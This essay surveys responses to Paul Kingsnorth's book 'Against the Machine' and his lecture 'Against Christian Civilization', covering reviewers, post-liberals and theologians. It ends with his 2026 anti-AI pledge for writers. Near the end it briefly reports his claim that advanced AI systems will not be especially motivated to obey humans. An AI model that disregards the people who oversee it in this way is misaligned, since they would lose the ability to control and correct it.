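Carman also objects that Kingsnorth never makes clear what the Machine is. Kingsnorth sees it in everything from the serpent of Eden to the growth of cities, and elsewhere he has suggested that it may have begun with writing. If a drive for ambition and control is the sign of the Machine, Carman asks, who is free of it? He finds Kingsnorth's largest claims too vague to call correct or incorrect.

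A religious reviewer in Crisis Magazine also found that many of the book's claims compete with one another. *Modernity and the Machine*, a Catholic review from Word on Fire, observes that Kingsnorth never settles on one description of the Machine, and quotes him comparing himself to Ahab, still circling the whale. Kingsnorth admits the difficulty, but he attributes it to the nature of the Machine rather than to a fault in the book.

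Kingsnorth's vagueness about the Machine raises a question for Christians that Mere Orthodoxy's *After the Machine* puts well. Words fail people and homes disappoint them because the world is fallen, yet nobody concludes that people should live without words or homes. If the Machine is the same fallenness at work in technology, perhaps it will always be there, and Christians should stay watchful without imagining a life free of it. If it is as old as Eden, it gives them no reason to treat the smartphone as a special emergency. Kingsnorth needs his claim that something has changed since the Industrial Revolution and is changing faster now, and he weakens that claim by also describing the Machine as ancient.

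Carman nevertheless ends close to Kingsnorth. He opens with Agatha Christie's story "The Cornish Mystery", in which Mrs Pengelley tells Hercule Poirot that she fears someone is slowly poisoning her. Her doctor says it is gastritis. Poirot is interested but waits until the next day to travel, and she is dead when he arrives. Slow poisoning works because each symptom has an innocent explanation, and certainty comes only when it is too late. Carman thinks technology may be harming people in this way, so they may have to act before they are confident of the details.

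This is a fair argument for taking a vague warning seriously, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to do next. Carman does not mention that Mrs Pengelley was right about the poison but wrong to suspect her husband. If Kingsnorth is right that something is dehumanizing people but wrong to blame science or cities, people who act quickly on his explanation could give up the wrong things. The argument works best for steps that would do little harm if the warning is false, such as keeping a phone out of a child's bedroom, and much less well for letting a civilization go.

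### What modernity has given

The sharpest attack came from City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. Its reviewer calls Kingsnorth's argument "an aesthetic pitch for poverty" and says he has "First World problems", since he has food, shelter, a laptop and holidays on other continents. Kingsnorth concedes that capitalism has raised living standards, but the reviewer complains that he mocks its every imperfection. The reviewer also objects that he blames the Enlightenment for the violence of the French Revolution and gives it no credit for free speech or civil rights, and argues that his indifference to clean water, cancer treatment, dentistry and refrigeration proves nothing about their worth.

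Sayers had already asked Kingsnorth whether he hates modernity. "Well, the easy answer is yes," he said, but he explained that by modernity he means a way of seeing rather than a period of history. He granted that modernity produces many good and useful things, but asked where it is going in the long term and what people are giving up for it. He also denied idealizing the past, saying that every period had the usual human problems and that it is a temptation to pick one and romanticise it. Hanby, by contrast, would like Kingsnorth to be more nostalgic, by which he means longing for the glimpse of eternity that earlier ages had, not for their living conditions.

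Kingsnorth answers the charge of nostalgia better than the charge about medicine. The City Journal reviewer asks which luxuries he would abolish, which goods he would ration and which medical advances he would renounce. Kingsnorth needs an answer even though he has no programme for government, because he admires the Luddites for rejecting, as he told Sayers, "certain types of technology" that were going to enslave them, and anyone who rejects certain types needs some way of choosing. His own life suggests one. He refuses smartphones, QR codes and AI, which watch people or think for them, but he is not reported to object to dentistry. In practice he makes distinctions that his theory tends to blur, and the book would be harder to attack if he had written them down.

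The same reviewer points out that Kingsnorth predicts the end of the "brief age" of prosperity without making an empirical case for it. That criticism is fair, and his answer to Sayers does not address it. A prediction about prosperity is a factual claim, and an intuition that something is wrong cannot replace evidence about energy, harvests or debt.

Surprisingly, City Journal's reviewer finds Kingsnorth persuasive about roots, and recommends throwing away the television, walking in the woods and using technology only as far as it serves one's family. On AI, the reviewer wonders whether Kingsnorth is "on to something". A defender of markets can thus adopt most of Kingsnorth's household rules while rejecting his view of the economy. Kingsnorth, who earns his living online, would presumably answer that the economy makes those rules so hard to keep.

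Paul Kingsnorth's website does not dwell on the disagreement. Its *What People Say* page quotes City Journal as saying that "his insights are sharp and layered", but replaces the sentence's opening words, "At their best", with an ellipsis. Authors' websites often do this, and Kingsnorth seems not to have answered the reviewers directly anywhere else.

### Withdrawal or ambition

Kingsnorth advises people to stop fighting over the West and build small cultures at its edges. Sayers called this a kind of secession, and Kingsnorth replied that the old order has already crumbled, leaving people free to start again from the bottom up. Since there is no central computer to smash, he thinks the only way to shut the system down is to see differently. Scharl finds this attractive, and Hanby thinks politics can't address the problem anyway. City Journal's reviewer prefers the Roman citizen's courage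 and civic duty to the monk's self-denial, and asks whether the Machine might be made to serve faith and tradition. That question assumes technology is fairly neutral, so not all conservative readers share Kingsnorth's view that it isn't. Charles Haywood, a right-wing American writer who reviewed the book on his own website, doubts that the fall of the West would be good and favours expansion into space.

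*Can There Be a Conservative Futurism?*, a New Atlantis essay published before the book, tried to give such ambition a religious basis. It names Kingsnorth as an example of a radicalism for which hardly anyone would give up modern comforts. The essay draws on Joseph Soloveitchik, an American rabbi who saw two sides of human nature in the two creation stories of Genesis. One Adam must master his surroundings to have dignity, and the other is contemplative and rooted. If both belong to human nature, the wish to control the world is not simply the rebellion against God that Kingsnorth's reading of Eden suggests. The essay calls for a vision of technology that is "postliberal but not premodern", with buildings that last for centuries and internet infrastructure run as a public utility, so that communities could refuse upgrades they thought harmful to children. Kingsnorth concedes in the book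 that the Machine is popular and that no popular revolution against it will come. Its popularity doesn't make him wrong, but it does mean that his advice is for a minority.

Douthat put several of these questions to Kingsnorth on 14 November 2025, on his New York Times podcast *Interesting Times*. The episode's title, *‘This Is the War Against Human Nature’*, is Kingsnorth's description of technology's expansion. He also said that there is "something very spiritually dark about the internet". They spent about nine minutes on the case for modernity and more than eight on the Antichrist, Elon Musk and the technology investor Peter Thiel. They also discussed *Alexandria*, Kingsnorth's 2020 novel, in which the last humans can choose to leave their bodies and live on as minds in a machine. They spent only the last three minutes on how to live within the Machine.

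Peter Thiel's fear is nearly the reverse of Kingsnorth's. Thiel has argued that the Antichrist would gain power by promising to protect the world from dangerous technology, whereas Kingsnorth suspects that the technology may be giving the Antichrist a body. Each man could therefore see the other's remedy as part of the danger. Evidence about AI would not settle which of them has interpreted the prophecy correctly.

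Douthat has given his own views as a guest on Conversations with Tyler. In *Ross Douthat on Decadence and Dynamism* (2020), recorded when he was promoting *The Decadent Society*, he explained why he feels Christianity must embrace a kind of futurist optimism. In *Ross Douthat on Why Religion Makes More Sense Than You Think* (2025), he explained why he is less apocalyptic than Thiel about the Antichrist. Like Kingsnorth and Dreher, he believes in the supernatural, but he does not take every powerful technology as a sign of the end times.

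Ross Douthat worries about digital life too. His April 2025 Times essay, "An Age of Extinction Is Coming. Here's How to Survive", argues that falling birth rates and fraying institutions are pushing civilization through a bottleneck, and that mastering digital tools may be the only way through, according to Reason's *Ross Douthat on Digital Alienation, Birth Rates, and Demographic Collapse*. Douthat told the magazine that he likes Italy and South Korea and would prefer that such distinctive cultures not disappear. That concern is very close to Kingsnorth's for people, place and the past, and the two men would probably give parents much the same advice about screens.

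Douthat and Kingsnorth disagree about "mastering" technology. Douthat hopes that people can learn to use these tools without losing their families and traditions, and then have a future to be ambitious about. Kingsnorth thinks the tools carry the values of the system that made them, and that someone who feels in control of his phone has probably stopped noticing what it does to him. Experience could settle part of this. Douthat's hope will look reasonable if communities that use the internet under strict rules keep their children and their faith over a couple of generations. If only Kingsnorth's "raw" ascetics, who refuse it, manage to do so, they will have the better case.

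### The post-liberals

Kingsnorth has more in common with the best-known post-liberals than they have publicly acknowledged. He cites Patrick Deneen, the political theorist whose *Why Liberalism Failed* (2018) became a founding text of the movement. *The postliberal war on economics*, a critic's article in The Argument, describes Deneen as seeing capitalism and all of modernity as a rebellion against an earlier moral order, in which free markets and individualism lured people into living beyond the natural limits of a finite earth. Kingsnorth came to almost the same view through environmentalism. But it is unclear whether Deneen or Sohrab Ahmari, a Catholic journalist who attacks corporate power from the right, has said anything of substance about the Machine. Compact, a magazine Ahmari helped to found, did review Kingsnorth's book, comparing it to a New York tour guide's tirade against Manhattan's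 street grid.

Mary Harrington, an English writer often grouped with the post-liberals, writes in an endorsement on the publisher's page that Kingsnorth has "captured the spiritual crisis of our time", and she calls the future he describes "post-human" and "machinic". She warmly praises his diagnosis and his prose, but endorsers don't normally use a blurb to say whether they share the author's remedy. Post-liberals generally look to government for a remedy, whereas Kingsnorth counts state power as part of the Machine.

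## Why did his attack on Christian civilization divide his admirers, and where does it place him?

In October 2024 Kingsnorth gave the Erasmus Lecture for First Things and attacked the idea of Christian civilization, which many of the magazine's readers cherish. R. R. Reno, the editor, reported an overflowing room and thunderous applause. The magazine printed the text in its January 2025 issue as *Against Christian Civilization*. In the following months, several Christian writers published replies, most of which praised Kingsnorth but rejected a large part of his argument.

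### The lecture

Kingsnorth begins at Little Bighorn, the battlefield where Custer made his last stand, and asks what it is like to live through the end of your own culture. He follows the life of Charles Eastman, or Ohiyesa, a Santee Dakota who was eighteen when the battle was fought. Eastman's father came back from an internment camp wearing a suit and professing a new faith, and sent him to an American school as if on a first warpath. Eastman became a doctor, a campaigner for Indian rights and a Christian missionary to his own people. At one meeting an old man told him that Jesus must have been an Indian, because he opposed great possessions and was inclined to peace, and that the white man had founded his civilization on other principles. Eastman came to believe there was no such thing as a Christian civilization, and that Christianity and modern civilization were irreconcilable.

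Kingsnorth thinks Westerners are now losing their own world. He follows the historian Christopher Dawson in treating the West as a creation of the Catholic Church, so he is not surprised that it falls apart as faith declines. He objects to people who want to revive Christianity to rebuild the culture, "regardless of its truth". He calls this civilizational Christianity.

One of his examples is Ayaan Hirsi Ali, a Somali-born writer and former New Atheist, who explained her conversion mainly by arguing that the West needs a unifying story to resist Chinese and Russian authoritarianism, Islamism and "woke ideology". Another is the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who tells churches in a short film to remind young men that they have a woman to find, an ark to build and a land to conquer. Kingsnorth points out that the film never mentions Jesus. Peterson also complains about fanatics who want "extreme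 limits on our wants", and Kingsnorth wonders what the Desert Fathers, the early Christian hermits of Egypt, would have thought of that. When Peterson tells the churches to stop fighting for social justice, Kingsnorth answers with the Letter of James, which condemns the rich for not paying their farm workers.

He then makes a larger argument from the Bible. God puts the first humans in a garden, and farming, metalwork, murder and cities all come after the Fall. When the Israelites ask for a king, Samuel warns them that he will take their sons for his wars and a tenth of their grain. Jesus tells his followers to give everything away, take no thought for tomorrow, love their enemies and never resist evil. Kingsnorth says that obeying these commands "would make the building of a civilization impossible". He adds that Western civilization rests on the seven deadly sins, since the economy would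 collapse in five minutes without greed and envy. He says that he hates Jesus's commands and that everyone, including himself, twists them.

### What his critics accept

Kingsnorth argues in the lecture that Christians must not use their faith as a tool for saving the West. He also makes the broader claim that the Gospel is at odds with civilization as such. He quotes Eastman, who had spoken only of modern civilization, and adds, "It is all civilization."

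Nearly all the critics accept Kingsnorth's narrow claim that people who reduce Christianity to a social programme hollow it out. Trevin Wax, writing for The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical website, calls the warning timely. Anglican Ink's *In Defense of Christian Civilization* (2025), first published in Public Discourse, calls it "an essential truth". Kruptos, a pseudonymous writer whom the newsletter Pomocon describes as friendly to the New Right, agrees in American Reformer's *Revealing the City of God*, saying that such people wear Christianity "as a skin suit". One exception is The Spectator Australia's *In defence of cultural Christianity* (2025), which names Kingsnorth as the leader of an attack on people who try to preserve Christian institutions and ethics whether or not their society still believes.

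Wax thinks Kingsnorth was unkind to Hirsi Ali, and compares him to someone who has entered a castle through one door and scolds another person for using a different one. The comparison is apt, because Kingsnorth began looking for a religion after deciding that the ecological crisis was spiritual. He too first wanted a faith partly for what it might do for a troubled culture, and came to believe it later.

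Kingsnorth's broader claim has few defenders. Cluny Journal's *Against the City of Noise* welcomes his warning about idolatry but finds his dismissal of cities "too extreme", arguing that civilization is only human sociability on a large scale and would have existed without the Fall. The Public Discourse essayist objects that Kingsnorth sorts believers into those who are serious and those who want to prop up society, and so leaves out the people who are both, who did most to hand down the faith. The essayist mentions the nuns who taught children to read, do sums and know their country's history, and who would be dupes on Kingsnorth's account.

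Kingsnorth also understates what civilization has achieved. He says it has lengthened our lives only to the span hunter-gatherers already enjoyed. Foragers who reach adulthood do often live to about seventy, but in the groups anthropologists have studied, roughly four in ten children died before fifteen.

He also doesn't hold to the wide claim throughout the lecture. Near the end he says that the monks built the West "just as surely as the soldiers did". He also quotes with approval the liturgical artist Hilary White, who calls Christian civilization the "secondary fruit" of Christian mysticism. If holiness can produce a civilization, the two can't be opposed in principle. These passages support a milder claim, that a Christian civilization comes only to people aiming at something else. This is the most persuasive idea in the lecture, and several of his critics already believe it.

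### Duties, swords and the city

Reno published his own response, *Christianity and Civilization*, in the same issue. He shares Kingsnorth's view that the pillars of the West are crumbling. But he thinks that being an American citizen formed by Western civilization gives him natural duties, including a duty to shore up those pillars. In his view, carrying out these duties no more betrays Christ than being a good husband does. A Christian may love family and country provided that he loves God more, an idea about the order of loves that goes back to Augustine.

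Kingsnorth cited Jesus's command to hate one's parents as proof that Jesus's teaching is uncivilized. Reno takes the command to mean that love of parents must come second, and says the same of love for Western civilization. Kingsnorth, who writes warmly about his parents, presumably reads the verse much as Reno does. If so, he would need a reason for taking the commands about wealth and war more literally.

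Reno's argument addresses how much a Christian should love his civilization, but not which parts of it deserve repair. A man whose wife is an alcoholic has duties to her, but they don't include buying her alcohol. Similarly, Kingsnorth could accept everything Reno says about duty and still refuse to help sustain an economy that he thinks runs on greed.

Peter Leithart, who leads the Theopolis Institute, a Christian study centre, replied in First Things with "For Christian Civilization". Like Kingsnorth, he believes that a civilization is dying, and he says that the church's task is not to repair it. But he complains that Kingsnorth starts reading Genesis at the second chapter and so misses the first, where God makes humans in his image and tells them to rule over the other creatures. Leithart takes this as a call to stewardship, which includes labour "and thus technology", and he describes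 Israel's tabernacle and temple as artificial gardens. This is a serious objection to a critic of the Machine, because it makes technology part of human nature before the Fall. It doesn't justify any particular technology, though, and Leithart says that the command doesn't permit anyone to despoil the earth.

Leithart also defends "saints with swords". He argues that if all coercion is incompatible with Jesus's teaching, then political power lies outside Jesus's reign, which is "precisely the premise of modern liberal politics". The charge is awkward for Kingsnorth, whom many opponents of liberalism admire. Leithart replies that Jesus sent his disciples to teach whole nations to obey his commands, and that the apostle Paul preached to governors and kings. But Paul stood before those rulers as a prisoner. His example shows Christians telling the powerful to repent, but it doesn't settle what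 a ruler who repents should do with his army.

Wax and Kruptos both object that Kingsnorth ignores the end of the Bible, where a city, the New Jerusalem, comes down from heaven. Wax adds that Kingsnorth sees the sins of the West but not its hospitals and schools, as if he had "one eye closed". He finds Kingsnorth's view of power "almost Anabaptist", after the radical Protestants of the sixteenth century, many of whom refused to bear arms or hold office. Wax thinks this is odd in an Orthodox Christian, whose church has so often been entangled with the state. Kingsnorth himself cites the resurgence of the Russian Church since 1980 as a reason for hope, though the Russian state has given it a great deal of help.

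Kruptos is the harshest of these critics. He points out that a garden is already an ordered place, and that cities are not sinful merely because they came after the first sin. People have always had to band together to get food, clothing and protection. He cites Charles Martel, who defeated a Muslim army at Tours in 732, and Joseph and Daniel, who served pagan kings. When Kingsnorth says that Jesus never told us to be responsible citizens, Kruptos answers with Paul's instruction to the Romans to obey the authorities and pay their taxes. He is less convincing when he says that the Bible does not speak of social justice because the phrase comes from Marxist theory, since James complained about unpaid wages long before Marx.

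### Kingsnorth's answer

Kingsnorth replied to his critics in early 2025 with a newsletter essay, "The Vagabond King". In the passages Kruptos quotes, he says he does believe in Christian cultures, which can be "real, if temporary and imperfect, things". But he distinguishes a culture, which grows from the bottom up, from a civilization, which rulers build from the top down by coercion. Christianity, he writes, has always been a "radical counter-culture". His model is Matushka Olga, an Alaskan saint who lived in quiet faithfulness. He also criticized Peterson's Alliance for Responsible Citizenship by listing things Jesus taught that responsible citizens would be unlikely to do.

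This answers some of the objections. Kingsnorth can now count the nuns' schools and many Christian hospitals as culture, and he no longer seems to want every believer to become a hermit. Cathedrals are harder to classify. *Paul Kingsnorth's Erasmus Lecture, Revisited* (Patheos, 2025) shares his doubts about imposing a Christian order on a decadent society, but argues that Notre Dame glorifies God even if some of the motives for building it were political. Most large Christian institutions have a similar history, combining the devotion of ordinary believers with money and orders from those in power.

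The distinction also makes the wide claim true almost by definition. If "civilization" means whatever rulers impose by force, it fits badly with the Sermon on the Mount. The real disagreement is over whether Christians may ever use force, and on that question he says little that Reno and Leithart could respond to. Kruptos asks what should happen if a Christian community becomes the majority. It would then have to settle disputes and restrain violent people, so a culture that grew from below would hold power.

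Kingsnorth's answer about the New Jerusalem is candid but weak. Leithart had told him in an email that heaven is a city, and he writes that the thought "makes my blood run cold". He is reacting to the Book of Revelation without interpreting it. He also calls Leithart a cautious proponent of civilizational Christianity. In the lecture, that term meant using religion without caring whether it is true, and Leithart clearly does care. By stretching the term to include Leithart, Kingsnorth shows that the Public Discourse essayist was right about the missing category.

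### If the West is the Machine

The dispute matters for technology because Kingsnorth thinks the modern West and the Machine are now the same thing. He had argued in a May 2023 newsletter essay, "The West Must Die", that people should let go of the West, and he gave a chapter of *Against the Machine* the same title. He told Sayers that the West may have been something else in the Middle Ages but is now a manifestation of the modern way of seeing, and that he does not want to defend it. He thinks its defenders often end up defending capitalism, or a 1950s conservatism that they would not want to live in themselves. He admitted he was in a bind because he comes from the West and would rather nobody dismantled the place where his children have to grow up. When Sayers read him a line from the chapter about letting the West die "so that we can live", he answered that the West has become an idol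 for its attackers as well as its defenders. He said that people who let go of it could concentrate on creating human-scale cultures again.

If the modern West is the Machine, someone who tries to save it will strengthen the technology that is destroying what he loves about it. For example, a reader who shares Hirsi Ali's fear of the Chinese Communist Party could easily conclude that Western companies must build the most powerful AI systems first. Kingsnorth would see that as strengthening the Machine in the name of Christ. Peterson's dislike of limits on our wants also tends to favor the Machine, because technological ascesis consists of such limits.

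Reno shows that a person can defend the West without defending what Kingsnorth calls the Machine. He uses the term for the doctors, insurers and foundations that he expects to press couples into screening embryos for defects. He wants to resist that pressure and also to repair Western institutions. He thinks the West still contains things other than the Machine, and that some of them may be useful against it.

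Kingsnorth's account of history leaves room for this view. Charles Repp, who reviewed the book for Philosophy Now, says Kingsnorth describes machine culture as born from the collapse of Christendom. In *The Last Dregs of Christendom*, an interview with the writer Jonathon Van Maren, Kingsnorth called the West the remnant of Western Christendom, which turned into Enlightenment liberalism and is now collapsing too. But if the Machine grew up when Christendom fell, Christendom had presumably been holding it back, which is a reason to want something like Christendom again. Kingsnorth can avoid this conclusion by following Mumford and dating the Machine back to ancient Egypt. He told Sayers that Rome was very machine-like as well. On that view every empire is a Machine, and perhaps medieval kingdoms were too. The lecture's broad claim depends on Mumford's history, but much of the book's sense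 of loss depends on the Machine having grown out of Christendom's collapse.

Kruptos raises the underlying question of whether the restless, conquering spirit of the West is the natural result of Christian civilization or a rebellion that grew up inside it. If it is a rebellion, a Christian could fight the Machine and defend Christian civilization at the same time.

### Left, right and neither

Kingsnorth kept speaking on conservative platforms after the lecture, but he did not adopt their politics. Sayers suggested that a reader of *Against the Machine* might be inspired to join marches like the large anti-immigration one that the activist Tommy Robinson had just led in London. Kingsnorth replied that this sort of Christian nationalism "is balls" and that his lecture had been an attack on that kind of idol worship. He said that anyone who starts talking about cultural or racial purity has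 "been suckered". He cited Simone Weil, the French philosopher who wrote *The Need for Roots* while working for the Free French in London. Weil thought that modern people really are uprooted, and that the Nazis had turned this into something monstrous.

He also criticizes the left. He told Sayers that his first reaction to the culture wars was to want to join the side fighting the "mad woke Left". He then wanted to live in a forest or a monastery, and eventually he understood why some people want to tear Western culture down, though he still dislikes much of what they say. He is "very happy" to be called a Luddite, and his biography at The Free Press reads "Writer, Orthodox Christian, reactionary radical, aspiring beekeeper". He applies the term "reactionary radical" to both English weavers and West Papuans resisting logging companies. He has long supported the West Papuans, and helped found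 the Free West Papua Campaign in 2004.

Reviewers and readers place Kingsnorth differently. When the lecture appeared, a reader of the American online journal Current commented that he was a "prized convert on the reactionary right" who was warning his hosts that he would not be their prop. John Halstead, who blogs about ecological collapse, wrote in December 2025 that Kingsnorth "falls back on a reactionary vision of nationhood" and compared that vision with older appeals to nature used to justify racism. Crisis Magazine asked whether prophets of doom offer a future any different from the catastrophes of the twentieth century. Kingsnorth told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that tribal thinkers can't work out whether he is left-wing or right-wing, and that his book makes sense as a "politics of refusal of the Machine".

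Halstead's charge is unfair to what Kingsnorth says about race, but Halstead does identify a risk. People and the past are two of the Four Ps, and nationalist marchers claim to defend both. Kingsnorth's safeguard is the command to love one's neighbour, which he told Sayers means everyone. That works for readers who share his faith, but a reader who accepts the talk of roots without the Gospel has much less to keep him from hating outsiders, which Kingsnorth warned the right would end up doing if it was not "very careful indeed".

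In February 2026 he returned to the subject of technology with *Writers Against AI*, which asks writers to pledge not to use AI in their work, not to support writers who do, and to support people whose work is entirely human-made. He wrote it partly in response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had warned that AI might soon amount to a "country of geniuses". Kingsnorth says these systems will not be especially motivated to obey humans. The passage he quotes from Amodei is less definite, and allows for anything from complete obedience to alien motives. Kingsnorth also has a personal grievance against Anthropic, which pirated four of his books, including *Alexandria*, and agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by writers and publishers.

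The manifesto does not mention demons or the Antichrist and makes no argument about the West, so an atheist novelist could sign it. Some of Kingsnorth's Christian allies might find it harder to sign. Read strictly, the second pledge would bar Kingsnorth from supporting Dreher, because Dreher used a chatbot a month later to check a list of AI incidents.

In *The Monthly Salon*, a newsletter from the same month, Kingsnorth wrote that he was recovering his health and would be "a lot less public" than in 2025. He had stopped using Substack's social feed because of its "culture war drivel". He planned to discuss *Against the Machine* in public only once that year, at a literary festival in Ireland, and to speak at a gathering in Norfolk about the saints of Britain. One of the few interviews he had agreed to was with a magazine for hand-tool woodworkers.
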